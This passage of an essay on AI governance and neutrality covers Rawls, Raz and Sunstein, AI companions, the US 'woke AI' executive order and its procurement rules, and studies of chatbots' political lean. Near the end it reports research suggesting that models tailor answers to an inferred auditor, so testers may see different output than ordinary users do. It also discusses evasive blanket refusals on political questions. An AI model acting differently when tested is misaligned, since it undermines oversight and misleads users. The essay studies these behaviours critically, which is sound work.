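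To its credit, the Institute also asked about each principle separately. Seventy-seven percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and 72 percent that AI should not supplant relationships such as family and friendship, so the support did not come from bundling the principles together. But people readily agree with a principle that sounds good and mentions no drawbacks. Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly, since 10 percent disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children. Strong disagreement never exceeded 4 percent for principles under the first heading but ran from 6 to 10 percent under the third and fourth, perhaps because people were getting tired. The poll is good evidence that voters in both parties reject a light-touch approach, but it does little to show that they support any particular rule.

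### Should the state be neutral about the good life?

In the same letter, Leo calls abortion and euthanasia gravely wrong and describes the family as founded on the union of a man and a woman. Many people who share his concern for data workers reject those teachings, so a government that wants to use his criteria for AI has to consider whether it can do so without taking a position on his religion.

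John Rawls, whose principles of justice applied to the Dutch benefits case, addressed this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that reasonable people in a free country will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, because people who think freely and carefully still reach different conclusions. He called a wide-ranging system of belief, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, a comprehensive doctrine. In his view, because laws coerce everyone, citizens deciding constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice owe one another reasons that people with other doctrines could reasonably accept.

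This is a version of liberal neutrality that applies to the aims of laws rather than their effects. A law against deceptive advertising is neutral even if it hurts one religious movement more than another, as long as legislators did not adopt it for that purpose. Rawls later added that citizens may offer religious reasons in public debate if they also give shared reasons in due course. For instance, a Catholic legislator could quote Leo on data workers as long as she could also argue her case on the basis of fair pay and safe conditions.

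Joseph Raz defended perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He cared about autonomy as much as most liberals do, but argued that an autonomous life is valuable only if the person spends it on worthwhile things. He concluded that the state may encourage good options and discourage bad ones, for example through subsidies, schools and taxes. He also observed that many good options, such as marriage or a profession, are possible only in a society with the right shared practices. He opposed coercing people merely for living badly, because coercion itself invades autonomy, and reserved it for preventing harm, which he understood broadly.

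The usual objection to Raz is that officials may be wrong about which lives are good, and that citizens who disagree will feel the state looks down on them. A perfectionist can reply that Rawls's rule applies only to the state. While legislators avoid judging what friendship is worth, a company can design an AI companion to maximise the hours people spend with it and so change what they expect from a friend. A defender of neutrality can answer that the state may forbid manipulation without ranking ways of life, but such a ban would not cover companions that are very pleasant without being manipulative.

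### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Rawls also explained how people with different doctrines could live under the same principles. In what he called an overlapping consensus, each group accepts a shared conception of justice for moral reasons drawn from its own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious freedom because God wants people to believe freely, and an atheist because conscience deserves respect. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. An overlapping consensus is more stable because a group that gains power still has its own moral reasons to keep the arrangement.

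In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement. People often agree on a particular result, or on a fairly specific rule, without settling the deeper theory. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some because it is useful to humans and others because they believe they have a duty to nature. Such agreements save time and let people who disagree respect one another. Sunstein recognised that they can also be mistaken, and that people may agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires.

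The Declaration is closer to Sunstein's idea than to Rawls's, because its signatories accept a list of demands about AI rather than a conception of justice for society as a whole. In the document version, only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble, which contains most of the reasoning, and the signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles. The text on the website in December lacked both the Institute's signature under the preamble and that phrase, so a reader might think that all the signatories had endorsed the reasoning too.

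The agreement is also partly a truce. Javorsky told Nguyen that participants kept saying they would not have the luxury of debating other issues unless they got this one right. That reason for setting disagreements aside weakens once one side thinks it can get what it wants alone. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, compared the harms of AI to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their politics. His comparison fits the principles on children, which signatories support for the same reason.

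Leo warns that agreement on human rights is not enough if people stop looking for their basis, because those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated population. He does not rely on faith alone, since he believes reason can find this basis by examining human nature. Rawls would still have treated Leo's account as one comprehensive doctrine among several, because many reasonable people reject it.

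The letter contains strong evidence that a theoretical foundation is not enough to reach the right conclusion. Leo acknowledges that the Church affirmed human dignity throughout its history and yet took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is incompatible with it. Popes even authorised enslavement in some cases, and Leo asks for pardon. He could answer that the foundation eventually allowed Catholics to recognise the error, which a mere truce would not have done.

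A shared theory is more useful when a new case comes up. The Declaration's signatories want developers not to design AI systems that would "deserve personhood", which implies that a machine could deserve it. Leo bases dignity on being human and loved by God, so it is hard to see how any machine could deserve personhood on his view. If somebody built a system that could suffer, Catholics would have a doctrine to reason from. The signatories would first have to argue about what gives a being moral worth, since some of them may think that only humans have it and others that suffering matters in any being.

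### Limits on AI companions

Both documents contain warnings about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. The four possible laws below are each given two reasons, one that a neutral state could give and one that depends on ranking ways of life.

| Rule | Neutral reason | Reason that ranks ways of life |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody under 16 may use a companion | Children cannot yet judge the risks | Children need real friends to grow up well |
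| The companion regularly reminds users that it is a machine | People need accurate information to choose freely | Only a person can be a friend |
| The companion may not plead with a user who wants to leave | Manipulation bypasses the user's own judgement | A good life is free of such attachments |
| Adults may use a companion for at most one hour a day | None that covers a well-informed, healthy user | Human company is better than a simulation |

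The first three rules could attract something like an overlapping consensus. A pastor, a union organiser and a secular liberal can each support them, and the state can justify them without deciding what friendship is. All three resemble the Declaration's principles on child protection, deceptive identity and addiction.

The fourth rule is different because a neutral state cannot act on the worry behind it. Leo worries less that people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they may gradually "lose the very desire" for genuine human connections. An example would be a widower who talks to an AI companion every evening. He knows it is a machine and sleeps better because of their conversations, but he has stopped going to his chess club. The state could limit use on health grounds if research showed that long conversations made people ill, but this would be a poor reason to restrict a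 man whose health has improved.

Raz would probably not force the widower to stop either. He could support a subsidy for the chess club, or a tax on companions to fund it. He might consider coercion if so many people withdrew that the others had no one left to play with, because they would have lost a valuable option through no choice of their own.

Leo sets a demanding moral standard but asks less of the law. He wants legislators to set age limits and hold service providers accountable for protecting children. For users in general, he stresses education in "digital sobriety" and technology that strengthens inner freedom. A supporter of neutrality could accept most of these laws, but not the view of friendship behind them.

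The Declaration is less neutral than one might expect from such a mixed coalition. It says AI "should not supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", and its examples include faith communities. This principle ranks some ways of life above others, and an atheist who finds no meaning in church could object to it. People with very different views can sign on to it because it does not specify who must do what. If a legislator turned it into a one-hour limit, the signatories who care most about individual liberty would have good reason to leave the coalition, while those who distrust government spending might leave over funding for youth clubs.

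### Who defines the common good?

UN advisers, OpenAI and a House of Lords committee have all said that AI should serve the common good. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2024) points out that saying so doesn't settle what the common good is, who defines it, or whether "common" refers to a town, a nation or humanity. He argues that AI governance has a democratic deficit, partly because those involved tend to deny that these questions are political and take a "technocratic shortcut". People can agree on some of the answers, but others should probably remain open to political dispute. Drawing on the republican tradition, he wants citizens to deliberate on these questions and to help make AI serve the common good through creativity and communication, and they need civic education to do this.

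Leo partly answers the question of whose good counts. Under subsidiarity, a family, a town, a nation and humanity each have a common good, and the smallest group that can handle a problem should do so. Parents should normally decide how their children use technology. But parents alone can hardly resist companies that make money from children's attention, so the state has to help. This division of work is reasonable, although people will disagree about when a family needs help.

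In the encyclical, Leo does not say who defines the common good. Cardinals elected him, and most of the people he addresses had no part in choosing him or his criteria. He writes that the Church does not want to take over the functions of the state or impose its truth from above, and he describes its social teaching as a process of shared discernment. However, he regards the core of that teaching as revealed, so shared discernment cannot change that core.

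The Declaration's process was open to a similar complaint. The Institute chose the 90 guests in private. Javorsky told Nguyen that a group of campaigners in a room has to "validate" its views with real people, which was the purpose of the poll. But the voters polled could only accept or reject sentences that others had written, while the members of the Swiss citizens' assembly wrote their own.

The best reply for both the pope and the coalition of campaigners is that they need no mandate to argue for their views, since they were not making law. Democratic deliberation would be worse if churches and unions kept quiet. Both also call for more public control over AI. Leo could add that majorities can be wrong about the common good, as they once were about slavery. Himmelreich's complaint that broad participation takes time would also apply to Coeckelbergh's active citizens.

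This reply is convincing as long as legislators treat the documents as arguments, but less convincing where one side can pay to be heard more widely. Hardin reported that the Institute would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states to promote AI regulation. AI companies can spend far more, which is a fair defence of the campaign but does not make it more representative.

The Future of Life Institute also called its opinion poll results "a clear mandate for policymakers", although voters give mandates in elections, after opponents have had a chance to answer. More respondents supported human control than democratic control. Eighty-five percent agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems, while 66 percent agreed that decisions about AI's role in work and society should require democratic support.

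## The US order on ideologically neutral AI

The Pro-Human coalition wants governments to write moral limits into the rules for AI companies. The Trump administration would rather leave companies free and keep what it regards as one side's morality out of the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). "Woke" is now mostly a hostile word for progressive views on race, sex and gender. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

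### Two principles for what the government buys

The order sets out two principles for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

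Trump's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when people asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024, and Google stopped it from generating images of people for several months. The pictures were factually wrong, whatever one thinks of diversity. Another example, a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, is a strange moral judgement rather than a factual error.

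The order binds federal agencies, which may buy only models developed in line with both principles. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market, so a company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under the order. The order also gives the public no rights, so someone who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue under it.

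### What suppliers have to show

Russell Vought, who directs the White House's budget office, issued the guidance for agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance covers nearly every language model an agency buys, apart from those in national security systems and those under free open-source licences. It expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

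Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the system, can also ask for the model's standing instructions, details of its content filters and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. It can ask about changes made to satisfy a foreign government, so a developer that had adjusted its model for the EU's AI Act might have to disclose that. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of taking the system out of service.

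Trump and Vought supplied a principle, a duty to hand over documents and a penalty, but no indicator. Vought mentioned pairs of prompts on political topics as one way to test for bias, but did not specify how much the two answers may differ. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable.

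### From principle to contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections. A trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI argued that nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy because language models produce probable answers. It proposed requiring commercially reasonable efforts, according to the Taiwanese news report *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (商傳媒, 2026).

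GSA largely gave way in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause hardly mentions the "unbiased AI principles" and no longer forbids developers to embed partisan judgements. Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If GSA ends a contract because of a supplier's failure, the supplier pays removal costs of at most 25 percent of the order's value. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

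Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, said "Hallelujah" when she saw that most of the references to the principles had been removed. She told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

The order and Vought's guidance remain in force, however. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent its buyers templates for putting the principles into tenders and contracts, and noted that compliance is mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells one model to two departments could therefore owe one reasonable efforts and the other full compliance with both principles.

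### The case against experts' values

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed the order. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. The government's web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" and lists "human flourishing" among the rewards for winning it. The plan thus has its own vision of a good society, in which technological leadership comes first and is supposed to bring the other benefits. It also recommends removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

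Vice President JD Vance had set out much of this thinking at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and promised American AI would stay free of ideological bias. The US declined to sign the summit's declaration, and has since decided to leave UNESCO and kept its distance from the UN meeting in Geneva. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

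This position has a serious argument behind it. Voters did not choose the twelve experts who wrote AI4People's principles or the Anthropic staff who wrote Claude's constitution, and cannot remove them. Yet the values that a few people build into a model reach hundreds of millions of others, who may not notice. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a tax debate can't easily see which arguments it left out.

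Ethical rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Vance suggested that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Suppose a compulsory ethics audit costs €200,000. That is 0.01 percent of a large company's €2 billion annual turnover, but 10 percent of a start-up's €2 million. The start-up may give up, and nobody will count its customers' loss of the product as a cost of the rule.

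Competition would let users, rather than the experts, judge how cautious or opinionated a chatbot should be. Nobody knows the right answer in advance. If a regulator gets it wrong, everyone has to live with the mistake, whereas a company that gets it wrong loses customers to its rivals. People could choose a Christian chatbot, a progressive one or one that never discusses politics.

### Whose neutrality, and at whose expense?

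Trump arguably chose values too, since the order names only one ideology as a danger and lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what freedom from DEI means in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, can also conflict. For example, whether banks reject black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances is an empirical question. A developer who trained a model to treat the whole subject as dogma would satisfy the order's hostility to DEI at the expense of truth-seeking.

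Trump's supporters can answer that DEI is only an example, that Vought dropped it, and that an elected president has a mandate that expert groups lack. The mandate is a good reason to let him choose the values, but it does not make his choice neutral.

A second worry is that the government can use its purchases to influence what companies say to everyone else. Developers have little reason to maintain a separate model for federal agencies, so a change made to keep a contract could also reach the public. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final clause leaves less room for "political weaponization" than earlier drafts, but that an official could still try to coerce a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that "ideological" might become code for content the government dislikes.

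Anthropic's experience gives this fear some basis. According to 商傳媒, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its systems without restrictions. Trump called it radical-left and woke and for a time told agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw it as a threat. Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than slanted answers, other suppliers could see that being labelled "woke" might lose them government business. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that an early draft of GSA's clause would have required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and that the agency had dropped this requirement by June.

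The administration can reply that every customer specifies what it wants, and that the order lets suppliers comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their models' ideological judgements. In a 2013 case about grants, the US Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on what it funds, but may not use funding to control what recipients say elsewhere. By that reasoning, rules for an agency's own chatbot are much easier to defend than pressure to change the version the public uses. There is also little sign that such pressure has worked. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's company, had changed significantly in response to Washington politics.

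Competition has a different weakness: it serves customers and ignores harm to third parties. A campaign may be satisfied with a model that writes it a million one-sided messages, but the voters who receive them had no say in the purchase. Existing laws against fraud and defamation, which defenders of the market can cite, deal mainly with falsehoods, and every sentence in the messages might be true. The cost of the start-up's audit is a good argument for lighter duties on small companies, but a weak one for exempting large ones.

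### Why perfect neutrality is out of reach

Under the order, models "shall be neutral". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. A moderate view is still a political view, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and its developer's intentions are hidden. Models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with opinions. Their answers vary, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

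These arguments rule out complete neutrality, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a model to campaign for one party. Fisher and colleagues agree, citing Joseph Raz, the defender of perfectionism, for the point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
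| One answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts | The choice of facts may hint at a side |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still persuade |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to a user's needs |
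| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | It may reinforce prejudices |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias may still be influenced |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different leanings | Users may face contradictory or unsafe answers |

The order is less absolute than its wording suggests, because it permits disclosure, which is a form of system transparency. The free-market argument relies on neutrality through diversity, which requires that models differ and that customers know how they differ. Fisher and colleagues suggest informing customers with a "political nutrition label" that has separate entries for areas such as economic and social policy. They leave open who would decide what goes on the label.

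### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model whether the US should abolish the Electoral College, the body of state electors that formally chooses the president. The model might give any of these answers.

| Type | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I don't give opinions on political questions. |
| Balanced | Supporters of abolition want every vote to count equally, wherever it is cast. Opponents think the present system protects smaller states and makes candidates seek support in more than a few big cities. |
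| Partisan | Yes. In 2000 and 2016 the candidate with fewer votes became president. Every citizen's vote should count the same, and only a national popular vote guarantees that. |

The refusal takes no side, but it is useless to a student writing an essay. It is also neutral only if the model refuses just as often when someone asks whether to keep the Electoral College.

The balanced answer is an example of reasonable pluralism, but it still involves choices. It leaves out people who would keep the electors but divide each state's in proportion to its votes. A reader who finds both sides equally convincing may also do nothing, which suits those who want to keep the system.

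The partisan answer contains a true statement about 2000 and 2016, so a fact-checker would not catch the slant. The order would allow this answer if the user had asked for the case for abolition. A developer could also provide output transparency by adding a warning that the answer takes a side. With reflective neutrality, a model would give this answer to a user who favours abolition and the opposite answer to a user who doesn't. Both users might be pleased, but they wouldn't hear the other side's argument.

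### How far models lean

In a 2025 study, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to political questions. People preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views, one of the researchers told Schaul (2026) in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Fisher and colleagues cite other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, so whether people prefer neutrality may depend on how researchers measure it.

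For the Washington Post, Schaul asked six newer models the study's questions, of which there were about 30, and limited each answer to 30 words. He recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The percentages come from Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column shows left-only answers minus right-only answers.

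| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but Grok took a side in nearly three-quarters of its answers and Gemini almost never did. An agency that looked only at the average lean would consider them equally neutral. The results also count against relying on diversity among models for now, because even Arya, which Gab advertises as conservative, leaned left.

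The results depend heavily on how the test is designed. OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic noted that Claude normally has more room for context. Fisher and colleagues had found that an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, presented several views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions. They used different questions and had GPT-4o itself classify the answers, so comparing the two results does not show that OpenAI's models became more partisan.

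A high score for balance isn't always good. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. In Fisher and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so requiring models to present both sides would lead them to misrepresent the facts.

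*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for a subtler kind of bias by giving models the same request about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and comparing the answers. GPT-5.5, for example, criticised Christianity under ten headings but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. An AI judge scored how evenly a model framed the two subjects (sentiment consistency) and how much it helped with each request (helpfulness consistency). The second score identifies models that look fair because they are equally evasive about everything, as with the refusal in the Electoral College example.

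GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at opposite ends of the Post's table but had similar scores for even framing, at 38.0 and 40.5 percent. Grok 4.3 scored 25.2 percent, the lowest of the leading models. Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts, which raised its framing score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of bias without making a model evasive.

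Paired prompts can detect unequal treatment that a user who sees only one answer would miss. But whoever chooses the pairs assumes that the two subjects deserve equal treatment. If one party's claim about unemployment is true and the other's is false, a truthful model should criticise the false claim more, and it would score worse on a test of symmetry for doing so. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) avoids the need to choose pairs, because it compares a model's predicted votes with those of real parties. This comparison shows where a model sits among a country's parties, but not which party is right.

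Models may also change their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three standard political questionnaires to six models, varied only the asker's claimed identity, and collected 30,990 responses. They concluded that such tests partly measure how a model tailors its answers to the person it infers is testing it. If so, a model could answer a federal tester differently from other users, and the test would not establish what those users are told.

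Tests of a model's answers reveal even less about its developers' intentions. The order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements, but a model can lean left because of the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers or a deliberate instruction. In the Post's test, Grok's answer on trans rights gave only a right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspected that someone had intervened. To find out whether a lean was intended, an agency would need the model's standing instructions and an account of its training. Vought's guidance allows agencies to request both but does not require them to.
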